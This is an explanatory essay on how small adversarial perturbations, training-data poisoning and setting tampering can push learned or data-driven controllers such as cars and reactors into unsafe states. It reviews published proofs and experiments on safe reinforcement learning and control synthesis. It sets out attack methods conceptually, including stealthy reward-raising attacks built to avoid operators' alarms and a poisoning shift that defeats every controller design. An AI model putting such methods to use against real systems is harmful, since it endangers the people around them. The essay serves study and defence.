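# How small adversarial changes can make a safe AI-controlled system unsafe after a security breach

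## How a security breach can turn a small change into an unsafe state

A learned controller is a program that turns sensor data into actions using a rule it learned in training, whereas older controllers follow rules written by engineers. Researchers have built or proposed learned controllers for cars, robot arms, power grids and air traffic. Such a controller can meet its safety requirements in every ordinary test and still fail after someone breaks into the system and makes a small change to the sensor data, the data it learns from, or the settings that govern its learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces research on inputs designed to fool learning programs back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier.

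A hypothetical car steers by a single front camera. Its policy, the rule that turns camera images into steering angles, is a neural network that has never let the car leave its lane in testing. An intruder then gets into the link between the camera and the computer and changes the brightness of every pixel by less than one per cent. A person would not notice the change, but the policy now steers slightly too far to the right, so the car is closer to the lane line when the camera takes the next image. The intruder keeps altering the images, and after a few seconds a wheel crosses the line, even though no part has broken and the software has run exactly as it did in testing.

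In *Adversarial Driving* (2021), Wu, Yunas and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of human driving and let it steer a car in a simulator. While the car was moving, they inserted altered images by exploiting a known weakness in a software framework that many robots use. The car drove off the road within seconds. An ordinary laptop processor could compute the changes for 20 to 30 images a second, fast enough to keep pace with the driving.

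### Safety and security

Engineers call a system safe when its failures do no unacceptable harm, and secure when attackers do not succeed against it. For AI, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent, treating safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operation. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by the direction of the harm, with safety covering what the system does to its surroundings and security covering what outsiders do to the system.

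Separating safety from security by intent usually gives the same result as separating them by the direction of harm. The car is hard to classify by intent, because its makers did not want the crash and the intruder did. It is easier to classify by direction, because the intruder damages the system and the system then damages the world. Lin and colleagues accept the same sequence in their example of a hijacked vehicle, where a security breach causes a safety failure.

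They also use an analogy to explain why the usual checks miss this. A sender can attach a checksum to a message, a short number computed from its contents, so that the receiver can detect most errors caused by noise on the line. This doesn't protect against an attacker who rewrites the message, because the attacker can compute a new checksum. Detecting the rewrite requires a code that depends on a secret key.

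Like a checksum, a record of safe driving is good evidence about accidental failures but no evidence about failures that an attacker causes deliberately. Suppose engineers estimate from testing that a policy fails once in a million situations. That figure is an average over the situations that came up in testing, weighted roughly by how often each came up. An attacker does not draw situations from that pool, and Qi and colleagues note that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may be one that an attacker can cause every time. For inputs that somebody has chosen, they recommend reasoning from the worst case.

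The same gap exists in reinforcement learning, which researchers use to train many controllers. The program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a condition, for example that the expected number of collisions stay under a limit. *The Faults in Our π*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) points out that an attacker can force even a provably safe driving policy into collisions by altering its sensor input. This can happen even if the proof is correct, because the proof typically assumes that the data reaching the policy describe the real world, and the attacker makes that assumption false. A policy that earns as much reward as its safety limit allows also often runs close to that limit, which may leave little margin for error.

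### From access to an unsafe state

A controller works in a closed loop. The policy receives an observation and outputs an action, which changes the world and leads to the next observation. Without an attacker, the observation matches the true state of the world, apart from ordinary sensor error. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual formal definition of an attack on observations, in which the world is in state s but the policy receives an altered state s̃ and acts on it. The attacker may pick any s̃ within a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon). In most studies, ε caps the change to each value, such as one pixel, but the attacker may change any number of values.

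The route from break-in to harm then has four steps.

1. Access: the intruder gets unauthorised control of a sensor link, a data store, a setting, the model itself or the path that carries commands.
2. Perturbation: the intruder makes a bounded change there.
3. Wrong action: the policy puts out an action that it would not have put out otherwise.
4. Unsafe state: the physical system ends up in a condition that its safety requirement forbids, such as outside the lane or above a voltage limit.

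The sequence can stop at any of these steps. Authentication may keep the intruder out, the change may not affect the system's action, or a separate monitor may overrule the action. The action may also be wrong but harmless. Qi and colleagues write that a compromised component can lead to damage but does not have to.

A rough calculation for the car shows why the last step matters. At 20 metres a second, with 80 centimetres between wheel and line, a heading error of one degree moves the car sideways by 35 centimetres every second, so it reaches the line in a little over two seconds. If the same error lasts for a single camera frame, a twentieth of a second, the car drifts less than 2 centimetres and the policy can steer back on the next clean frame. Small errors like this must persist to accumulate, so an experiment that shows a wrong steering angle on one photograph gets only as far as step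 three.

The effect of interference can depend on how often it occurs. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two published driving programs on a 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator, altering only the camera images. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for every collision or ignored red light. One of the programs, Transfuser, scored 100 without interference. Adding faint ghost objects to every fourth image, with no pixel value changed by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, lowered its score to about 1. Adding ghost objects to every eleventh image, or about two images a second, lowered it to 60, the score for one collision with another vehicle.

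These numbers are noisy. Altering every image, which gave a score of 23, did less damage than altering every fourth. The second program, Interfuser, scored only 74 with no attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored 100 under three of nine settings of a different attack. The tests used only one route, so although they show that intermittent changes can be enough to cause a crash, they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

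A driving score also mixes task performance with safety. Many studies have the attacker minimise the policy's reward, but a car that stands still all day earns very little reward and endangers few people. To learn whether an attack makes a controller unsafe, researchers have to count violations of the safety requirement separately, a measure called the safety cost.

### Where the intruder gets in

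The sensor channel is the entry point in the opening example, and altered observations are among the most heavily studied attacks on controllers of this type, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an intruder who controls only some of a vehicle's sensors and adds a false component to their readings. The intruder has no model of the vehicle or its alarm system, and works out what to add from long recordings of normal driving. The attack still depends on two demanding assumptions, that the intruder can listen in undetected for a long time and that the vehicle will later drive under conditions like those in the recordings.

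An intruder can also do slower damage by altering stored training data. Many reinforcement learning programs save past observations, actions and rewards in a memory and reuse them throughout training. Someone who can write to that memory can poison it, altering records so that the program learns a worse policy. The effect may appear long after the intruder has left. An attacker can also corrupt the rewards. Behzadan and Munir describe a car whose reward depends on its distance from the destination as measured by GPS, so false GPS signals can teach it to go the wrong way. Poisoning is a continuing risk for online learners, which keep updating themselves from new data while in use.

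Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before or during training. They include the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the policy, and the discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. A small edit to a hyperparameter can have a large effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty for a collision 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its full size. Lowering the factor to 0.95 reduces this to 0.6 per cent, so that collision has almost no influence on training.

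*Stable but Unsafe* (2026) examines systems in which an AI agent adjusts a conventional controller's settings during operation. These settings include the feedback gains, which determine how hard the controller corrects a given error. A malicious update arrives through what looks like the legitimate configuration route, while all sensor readings and commands remain genuine. Checking that the updated controller is stable does not establish safety, because a stable controller returns a car to its target after a disturbance but may let it swing across the lane line on the way back.

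An intruder may also replace or edit the model's weights, the numbers inside the neural network that make up the policy. NIST includes suppliers of model technology among the possible sources of such tampering. An intruder who controls the command path from the controller to the steering motor or valve can send a different action from the one the policy chose. The quality of the policy then no longer matters, and the intruder may not need to make a subtle change.

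The discussion above doesn't cover physical changes made without a breach, such as putting a sticker on a road sign. Passwords and encryption don't prevent these changes. NIST treats such "physically realizable" attacks as a separate class. Unlike a digital change, the altered object has to keep working from different distances and angles and in different light. Behzadan and Munir mention a related case in which the attacker steers a learned driving system by rearranging obstacles on the road.

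The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because some attacks create false data inside the machine without the attacker logging in to anything. Two of the attacks that Sahu and colleagues simulated work this way. One uses sound waves to disrupt a camera's image stabiliser, and the other uses electromagnetic interference to distort the picture as it leaves the sensor.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its structure and weights, and can calculate which change will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Researchers call the cases in between grey-box. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and describes the white-box assumptions as very strong and useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. However, a security breach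 can make those assumptions more realistic, because an intruder who can copy the model file gains white-box knowledge.

Even without the file, an attacker can train a substitute model on the same task, compute harmful changes for it and apply them to the target. These changes also work on the target surprisingly often, an effect researchers call transfer.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested both kinds of attack in an early study of reinforcement learning, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They used three algorithms to train policies for four Atari games. In many cases, a white-box change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Changes computed on a substitute policy did less damage but still lowered scores markedly in most games. A change of 0.001 is too small to survive in an ordinary 8-bit image, so an intruder would have to insert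 it after the computer had converted the image from that format.

### Why small changes add up

If the policy steered by one number, such as the measured distance from the lane centre, an attacker with a small budget could do very little. Shifting the reading by one centimetre would make the car drive about one centimetre off centre. But a camera image contains many thousands of numbers, and the attacker may shift all of them at once.

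*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how small changes to many inputs add up in a linear unit, the simplest part of a neural network, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker changes input i, which has weight wᵢ, by ηᵢ, the output changes by the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. If each change is capped at ε, the attacker can increase the output most by raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Every product is then positive, and the output rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

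Suppose a system's output is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each weight has size 0.1, and an attacker changes each input by 0.01. If the attacker chooses the signs of the changes so that they all push the output in the same direction, the output moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. For a steering command between −1 and 1, that is enough to go from straight ahead to full lock. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, and is 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03.

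Running more random tests hardly helps. In a million trials of this kind, the largest shift would be around 0.15, and the chance that a given trial reaches 0.5 is below one in 10⁵⁴. An engineer could test the unit for years with random input noise as large as the attacker's change and wrongly conclude that it was robust.

Even an attacker who gets only 60 per cent of the signs right, perhaps by working from a substitute model, shifts the output by 0.2 on average, which is more than the largest shift in the million random trials.

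In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied programs that sort inputs into classes. They proved that random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest well-chosen change to alter the result of a linear classifier with d inputs, and they extended the proof to classifiers whose boundaries between classes curve only slightly. They also analysed an attacker who can choose freely only within a randomly selected part of the input space. If that part has one hundredth of the full number of dimensions, the attacker needs a change ten times as large as the minimum, which may still be invisible in a large image.

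Wu and colleagues' driving network behaved much as one would expect from this. Each input image contains 153,600 numbers, and steering ranges from −1 to 1. The table shows the average shift in steering over 800 attacks and, for comparison, the shift caused by random noise of the same size per pixel.

| Size of change per pixel (ε) | Random noise | Change computed for each image | One fixed change for all images |
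|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.1448 | 0.0373 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.4779 | 0.1109 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 2.4469 | 0.1275 |

At ε = 1, the chosen change moves the steering about 240 times as far as noise does. (The square root of 153,600 is about 390.) The change in the last column may be more worrying for a real system, because the attacker prepares it in advance from driving records and then needs no access to the live image or the model. It is far weaker than the chosen change, but at ε = 1 it still moves the steering about 55 times as far as noise does.

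The table also shows that the linear account stops fitting when the change grows from 0.1 to 1. In a linear system, this tenfold increase would produce a tenfold larger shift, but the computed attack's effect grew by a factor of only 3.3. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested linearity directly and found that image networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in random directions, which contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption about real networks. Their arithmetic explains why many small changes can add up, but it only partly explains what happens inside a deep network.

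Some controllers can also turn a small change in input into an abrupt change in output. The planner in *Off the Rails* (2026) scores a fixed set of candidate paths and follows the highest-scoring one. Nearly invisible changes to the camera image shifted the scores enough to switch its choice from a path in the middle of the lane to one off the road or in the wrong lane. To attack this kind of planner, an attacker only has to close the gap between the best score and the score of a dangerous alternative.

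Training with random noise does not remove the weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Without noise in training, the network misclassified 89.4 per cent of images that had been changed to fool it. They then tested two kinds of random noise, each with the same maximum size per pixel as those changes. The network still misclassified 86.2 per cent of the changed images after training with one kind and 90.4 per cent after training with the other. Training on images changed to fool the network, a method now called adversarial training, reduced the error rate to 17.9 per cent.

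## Proofs about controllers that have finished learning

Wu and colleagues measured how far altered images could push one driving network off course, whereas a proof can cover every policy that meets its conditions, including policies that nobody has trained yet. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves several such results about safety. They apply to a controller that has finished learning and an attacker who changes only what the controller observes, leaving the policy, the machine and its surroundings as they were.

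### Maximising reward under a safety limit

Researchers usually model safe reinforcement learning as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the policy picks an action, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The step then produces a reward r and a safety cost c, which is positive only if the new state is unsafe and never exceeds a maximum C.

Two totals describe how well a policy π (pi) does over a run. Both use the discount factor γ (gamma) to give later steps less weight:

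- V_r(π) is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
- V_c(π) is the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest V_r(π) among those with V_c(π) ≤ κ. People choose the limit κ (kappa), which works as a safety allowance. Because V_c(π) is an average over many runs, a policy can meet the limit and still exceed κ in some of them.

Suppose a delivery car earns reward for distance covered and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends too close to the vehicle in front. With γ = 0.99, a car that tailgates at every step has the highest possible total cost, 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The car's owners set κ at 5.

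### Why the best safe policy has no margin

Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the limit. A tempting policy for the car might tailgate to arrive sooner. Every tempting policy must break the limit, because no policy that respects the limit can earn more than the best policy that does.

Some tasks have no tempting policy. If the allowance for safety cost is large enough that the highest-reward policy stays within it, engineers can train for reward alone and still get a safe policy. Liu and colleagues exclude such tasks.

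In a task that has a tempting policy, they prove that the best safe policy uses its whole allowance, so that V_c = κ. Suppose the car's best safe policy earned 100 at an expected cost of 3, leaving 2 of its allowance unused, and a tempting policy earned 150 at an expected cost of 23. A third policy could choose between them at random at the start of each run, following the tempting policy with probability 0.1 and the safe one otherwise. Its expected cost would be 0.1 × 23 + 0.9 × 3 = 5, exactly the allowance, and its expected reward would be 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 100 = 105. This policy respects the limit and earns more than 100, so the original policy was not the best safe one. The same construction works whenever some of the allowance is left over.

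The new policy has to store the outcome of the coin toss for the whole run, which an ordinary policy cannot do because it reacts only to the current state. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the result for an enlarged set of policies that have this kind of memory. They add that most tasks don't need the enlargement, because the combinations of reward and cost that ordinary policies can reach form one connected region. This argument seems incomplete to me, since connectedness guarantees only that some ordinary policy has a cost of exactly κ, and a different policy may earn more reward.

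The result also holds only on average. The coin-tossing policy has an expected cost of 3 in 90% of runs and 23 in the other 10%.

If the limit κ is 5, a policy with an expected cost of 3 stays within the limit under an attack that adds 2, but any increase pushes a policy with an expected cost of 5 over it. If no collision is acceptable, κ is 0 and the result becomes trivial, because costs cannot be negative and every safe policy therefore has an expected cost of 0. The margin that matters then is the distance or time between the car and a collision, which the expected cost does not measure.

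### An attack that raises cost and an attack that raises reward

These results suggest two attacks, both of which feed the policy false observations within the perturbation budget ε. The cost-maximising attacker chooses the observations that make V_c as high as possible, which is the obvious way to attack a policy with no margin.

The reward-maximising attacker makes V_r as high as possible, which is also what ordinary training tries to do. If the attack succeeds in making the best safe policy earn more than before, the policy and attacker together behave like a policy that earns more than the best safe one. This is a tempting policy, and every tempting policy breaks the limit. The attacker can therefore cause a violation without any information about the safety cost.

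For the delivery car, such an attack might make the gap to the vehicle in front look slightly longer than it is. The car would then follow more closely and arrive early, so someone who watched only journey times would conclude that it was driving better than usual.

Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the reward does not fall. They argue that speed and distance to the goal are easy to monitor, whereas many safety signals don't change until the machine hits something. They considered a stricter definition that also counts an unexplained rise in reward as suspicious, but operators usually set alarms for poor performance, not good performance. Anyone who records the safety cost itself can still detect a stealthy attack, so an operator who logged following distances would notice the attack on the car.

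A best attacker of each kind always exists, and it does not need to act at random. Liu and colleagues prove this by treating the attack as a separate decision problem, in which the attacker's action is to choose a false observation and the finished policy is part of the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) had already proved the same for attackers who lower the reward, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An intruder could therefore, in principle, prepare a fixed table with one false observation for every true state, though the proof does not cover how hard that table is to compute.

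In practice the attacker searches for a good false observation at each step using a critic, a second network that estimates the total reward or cost after an action. Starting from the true observation, the attacker calculates which small change would make the policy choose an action with a higher estimate, applies it, trims the result to fit the budget and repeats. Liu and colleagues' version takes less than 10 milliseconds, but it needs white-box access to the policy and a critic for that policy.

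This search is an approximation, because the critic's estimates assume that the attack stops after the current step. In two of Liu and colleagues' six simulated tasks, the reward-maximising search lowered the reward. An exact search would never do so, because the attacker could always leave the observation unchanged.

### How much one altered observation can cost

Liu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage. If the attacker alters a single observation and then stops, the expected safety cost rises by at most

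2Lε(pC + γC/(1−γ)).

As before, ε is the perturbation budget, C the highest safety cost of one step and γ the discount factor. The other two symbols are new:

- L measures how sharply the policy reacts. When the observation changes by some amount, the policy's action probabilities change by at most L times that amount. The theorem measures the change in probabilities by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with no overlap.
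- p is the highest probability, over all possible actions, that the next state is unsafe.

The proof multiplies two upper bounds. The change in probabilities, summed over all actions, is at most twice the total variation distance, which gives 2Lε. The cost after any action is at most pC for the next step, plus γC/(1−γ) if every later step is also unsafe.

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p = 0.1 and C = 1, the first factor is 0.1. For γ = 0.9, the second factor is 0.1 + 9 = 9.1, so the bound is 0.91. For γ = 0.99, the second factor is 0.1 + 99 = 99.1, so the bound is 9.91. A rise of 9.91 from one altered observation would be serious against an allowance of 5, but the theorem gives only an upper limit and does not show that any attack can reach it.

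Halving L halves the bound, so a smoother policy has a better guarantee. A small experiment in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) is consistent with this. A network with a built-in limit on how fast its output can change kept a simulated pendulum upright under attack, with minor oscillations, while a standard network could not.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that a policy should keep its distance from unsafe states, which lowers p. The advice is sensible, but the formula barely supports it. Setting p to zero lowers the bound for γ = 0.9 only from 0.91 to 0.90, because nearly all of the bound comes from the assumption that one wrong action could leave the car unsafe at every later step. Distance therefore helps mainly by giving the car room to recover, which an earlier line of the proof can account for because it uses the policy's actual expected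 cost from the next state onwards. If the car can recover well enough to keep that cost below 0.5, the bound becomes 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.055, about 6 per cent of the original figure.

L = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but real policies may have a much higher L. In the earlier example of a linear unit with 1,000 inputs and weights of 0.1, the output moved by 100 times the change to each input.

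L also depends on how random the policy is. Liu and colleagues' policies output a bell curve of possible actions rather than a single action. If an attack shifts the centre of the curve by 0.1 and the standard deviation is also 0.1, the total variation distance is 0.38. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the same shift gives a distance of almost 1. Wu and colleagues attacked a network that outputs one exact steering angle. For such a network, two different angles count as completely different actions however close they are, so L is not finite wherever the output varies smoothly, and the theorem does not cover the network.

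### When the attacker alters every observation

For an attack that lasts the whole run, Liu and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most

κ + 2LεC × (1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)²) × (p + γ/(1−γ)),

where p is now the highest value for any state. They call this bound tight because it shrinks to κ when ε or L is zero. That is a weak sense of the word. It means the formula is right when there is no attack, and says little about how close it comes to the truth when there is one.

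*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) later gave a tighter bound. It limits the damage from a K-step attack to the discounted sum of the one-step bound over those K steps. As K grows, this sum approaches the one-step bound divided by 1−γ. For a single controller, this limit equals Liu and colleagues' formula without the term containing 4γLε.

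The table compares these bounds for the same values of L, ε, p and C as before. The last two columns show the possible increase over the policy's cost without an attack.

| γ | Highest possible total cost | One observation altered | All altered, Liu and colleagues | All altered, from Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 25.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.91 | 20,613 | 991 |

Liu and colleagues' bound is useless in both rows because it exceeds the largest possible cost, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The newer bound is barely informative for γ = 0.9 and useless for γ = 0.99, so neither formula gives safety engineers a usable number for a long attack. Liu and colleagues' formula would guarantee something at γ = 0.99 only if the product Lε were below about 0.0025, a twentieth of the value used here.

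The worst-state bound is loose partly because it treats every state as the most fragile one. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) replaces the worst state with an average over the states that the policy visits when it isn't under attack. The paper derives its bound for reward, but the same derivation holds for safety cost. The rise in cost is then at most 2C/(1−γ)² times the average shift in action probabilities that an attacker can cause. With γ = 0.9 and C = 1, the multiplier is 200. Suppose the attacker can shift the probabilities by 0.05, but only in one visited state out of a hundred. The average shift is then 0.0005 and the bound is 0.1, whereas the worst-state bound is 10.

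Engineers can estimate such an average from records of ordinary runs if they can calculate the largest shift in each state. Andam and colleagues also found that the multiplier in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 bound on lost reward was slightly too small. For γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, it should be 200, not 182.

Zhu and colleagues focus mainly on teams of cooperating robots, where an attacker alters the observations of m of them. Their bound grows with m², so compromising three robots multiplies it by nine. They therefore suggest that compromising more robots may do more harm than making larger changes. I think the square comes from their method of proof. If the robots are switched to their false observations one at a time, each switch adds at most what a single robot can add. Under the same assumptions, the bound then grows only in proportion to m, so compromising three robots triples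 it.

### Checking a policy against the worst attacker

Defenders can also use the cost-maximising attack. Liu and colleagues point out that a policy that stays within κ against the exact cost-maximising attacker stays within κ against every attacker with the same budget, which is why they train policies under attack. Staying within κ against the quick search described above does not provide this guarantee, because that search may miss the worst false observation.

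*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the worst cost without building an attacker. It starts with a rough estimate of the future cost of each action in each state. It then updates each estimate to the immediate cost plus γ times the highest estimated cost among the actions that an attacker could provoke in the next state. Repeating this update leads to the highest total cost that any attack within the budget can cause. For a neural network, the method has to approximate both the costs and the set of actions an attacker could provoke, so the result is an estimate.

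Xu and colleagues also argue that models with a fixed budget per step miss attacks whose changes build on one another over time. This isn't true of the exact attacker, which already chooses each false observation for its effect on the rest of the run. The objection applies if the changes can grow beyond the fixed budget, or if the defenders trained only against the short-sighted search.

Other papers prove guarantees about reward. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) adds random noise to the observations to guarantee a minimum expected reward under attack. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) finds that training a policy to be more cautious raises such a minimum up to a point, then lowers it.

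### Whether the assumptions hold

The proof that the reward-maximising attack works assumes a budget large enough for the attacker to raise the reward above that of the best safe policy. Liu and colleagues give no formula for the required budget, which depends on the task and the policy. For a very smooth policy, a realistic budget may be too small. Only experiments can show whether a realistic budget is enough for a particular machine.

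The proof also assumes that the policy is the best safe one among all possible policies. A trained network can be no better than its design and training allow. If the network drives poorly, a false observation could in principle push it towards better actions, raising its reward while keeping it within the limit.

The claim that there is no margin also requires a truly optimal policy, and Liu and colleagues' policies were not at the limit. Without an attack, their average costs in the six tasks ranged from 0 to 4.55 against a limit of 5, and four were below 1.4. Both attacks still pushed all six over the limit. A lack of margin can't be the main reason those four failed, so their networks must have reacted strongly enough to small changes to use up the margin they had. I therefore don't expect a stricter κ in training to solve the problem by itself, although it does give a policy more room.

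The last assumption is that the task has a tempting policy. Without one, no policy earns more than the best safe one, so the reward-maximising attacker has nothing to gain, though the cost-maximising attacker can still do harm. Tempting policies seem likely wherever speed or output conflicts with safety, as in driving, but engineers can remove them by changing the reward. If the delivery car earned nothing for distance covered while tailgating, it would have much less incentive to tailgate.

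### Where the fragility comes from

For tasks without a safety limit, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy need not give up performance to be robust. The proof assumes that small changes to the observation never alter which action is truly best. Under that assumption, the policy that earns the most reward without an attacker also earns the most against the strongest attacker.

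They also argue that in complex tasks the assumption fails in only a small part of the possible states, mainly near points where two actions are equally good. But a system may reach those states often. A car, for example, reaches the point where braking becomes better than coasting every time it approaches a junction.

This does not contradict Liu and colleagues. A policy that has to use exactly its full allowance may need to mix two kinds of behaviour, as the coin-tossing car does, and Li and colleagues' assumption largely rules out ties between behaviours. Their theorem also covers only reward.

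If the ideal policy is robust, something else must explain why trained policies fail so easily. Li and colleagues argue that training usually makes the average error small, which is not enough to make a policy robust. They prove that in some tasks, a program's estimates of how good each action is can be almost perfect on average, even though nearly every state is close to one in which the program picks a bad action.

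Suppose, for example, that the state is a single number between 0 and 1, and the program makes mistakes only in ten evenly spaced slivers, each 0.0001 wide. Tests in random states will find a mistake once in a thousand tries on average. But no state is more than about 0.05 from a sliver, so an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can provoke a mistake almost anywhere.

In the same example task, keeping the largest error small confines the vulnerable states to a narrow band around the point where the best action changes. Li and colleagues therefore train against an approximation of the largest error, since the exact value is too hard to compute. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory and the method to programs that learn a policy directly, and tests them on simulated robots. The theorem shows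 that such slivers can exist, but does not show that trained networks contain them.

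## Proofs about systems that learn from altered data

The attackers in Liu and colleagues' proofs change only what the policy observes. When the attack stops, the policy acts as it did in testing, because the attack did not change the policy itself.

An intruder who alters the data a system learns from does not need continued access to keep the system unsafe. Engineers often run a machine, record what it does and compute a controller from the record. If someone changes the record before that computation, the fault becomes part of the controller and remains until somebody designs a new one. The controller then responds wrongly even to genuine sensor readings.

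Online learners can recover if they keep receiving clean data. Suppose a car keeps an estimate of its braking distance on each road, and each new measurement moves the estimate 1 per cent of the way towards the measured value. Once the intruder has left, 69 measurements halve the error. But if false data make the safest road look slippery, the car may avoid that road and never take those measurements. If it tries the road on one trip in a hundred, halving the error takes about 6,900 trips.

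### A shift that defeats every design

Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, study controllers that engineers compute directly from recorded data. The machine is linear, which means that its next state is a weighted sum of its current state and the control input:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k).

Here x is the list of numbers that describe the state at step k, u is the input, and the matrices A and B contain the weights. The designer does not know A or B, so they apply a varied series of inputs, record the states that follow, and use this data to choose a feedback rule, u = Kx. The rule should make the machine stable, meaning that its state returns to zero after a disturbance.

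Each entry in the record consists of a state, an input and the next state. The attacker leaves the inputs alone and adds δ (delta) times the current state to the next state. The altered record fits a machine with A + δI in place of A, where I is the identity matrix. In this apparent machine, the next value of each state variable includes an extra δ times its current value.

Suppose the true machine has one state variable and follows x′ = 1.2x + u, where x′ is the next state. Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 20 per cent at each step. With δ = 2, the designer sees x′ = 3.2x + u and chooses u = −2.7x, expecting x′ = 0.5x, which would halve any deviation at each step. On the real machine, the same rule gives x′ = 1.2x − 2.7x = −1.5x, so the controller overshoots zero by more each time. A deviation of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, and after ten steps it is about 58.

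Any other rule that stabilized the apparent machine would also have made the real one unstable. The apparent machine is stable only if its factor lies between −1 and 1. The real factor is always 2 lower, so it lies between −3 and −1, outside the stable range.

For a machine with several state variables, the same argument applies to the eigenvalues, the factors by which the controlled machine multiplies its state along particular directions in one step. The machine is stable only if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size. The attack makes each apparent eigenvalue differ from the real one by δ. If |δ| is at least 2 and the apparent eigenvalues are all smaller than 1 in size, the real ones are all larger than 1 in size.

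The attack therefore works as long as the designer makes the apparent machine stable, even if the attacker has no model of the machine and doesn't know how the designer computes K. But the proof assumes that the machine is linear, that the record has no measurement noise and that sensors measure every state variable. In a simulation with measurement errors of up to 0.05, a shift of −2 still made every real eigenvalue larger than 1.

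This is not a small change, since the attacker adds twice the current state to every recorded next state. This simple method also doesn't always work, because in a continuous recording each entry's next state is the following entry's current state, and the attacker can't change one without the other. Digge and colleagues therefore give a second method, which writes a complete false history, the one that a machine with A + δI would have produced from the same starting point and inputs.

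To write it, the attacker must work out, without knowing A, how the error introduced so far would evolve in the real machine. Because the machine is linear, the attacker can do this by looking for a combination of recorded entries in which the states add up to the error and the inputs cancel. The same combination of next states gives what the error would have become one step later.

Digge and colleagues call the result difficult to detect because a real linear machine could have produced the false history, so a check for internal contradictions would find none. But the size of the numbers may reveal the attack. In their test on a simulated chemical reactor, with 15 recorded steps and δ = −2, the false states grew exponentially and visibly departed from the true ones within a few steps.

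The false record would show the same growth for many other machines. If a machine is stable without control, all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1, and a shift of 2 makes them all larger than 1. The record then describes a machine whose state keeps growing when it is left alone. An engineer who has seen the real machine settle by itself could reject the data without any statistical test.

### When a small shift is enough

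Digge and colleagues prove that for any shift smaller than 2, some rule stabilises both the apparent machine and the real one. An attacker therefore needs a shift of 2 to defeat every possible design. A smaller shift may still succeed, because the designer has no way to know which rule stabilises both machines and may choose another.

Suppose δ = −0.2. The machine that follows 1.2x + u now appears to follow 1.0x + u, so it looks easier to control than it is. A designer who chooses u = −0.1x expects each step to multiply a deviation by 0.9, but it actually multiplies it by 1.1, so the deviation doubles about every seven steps.

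Such a gentle rule is reasonable when control effort must be kept low. A standard method of optimal control minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. If effort has 90 times the weight of deviation, the best rule for the apparent machine is exactly u = −0.1x.

The table shows the smallest shift that stops the real one-variable machine from returning to zero, if the attacker chooses the more harmful sign.

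| Factor the designer aims for | Smallest harmful shift, \|δ\| |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 |
| Any stable factor | 2 |

A designer can therefore protect the system by aiming for a factor near zero, but this requires more forceful control. Similarly, the safe policies in Liu and colleagues' proofs are easy to push over the limit when they have used up their allowance.

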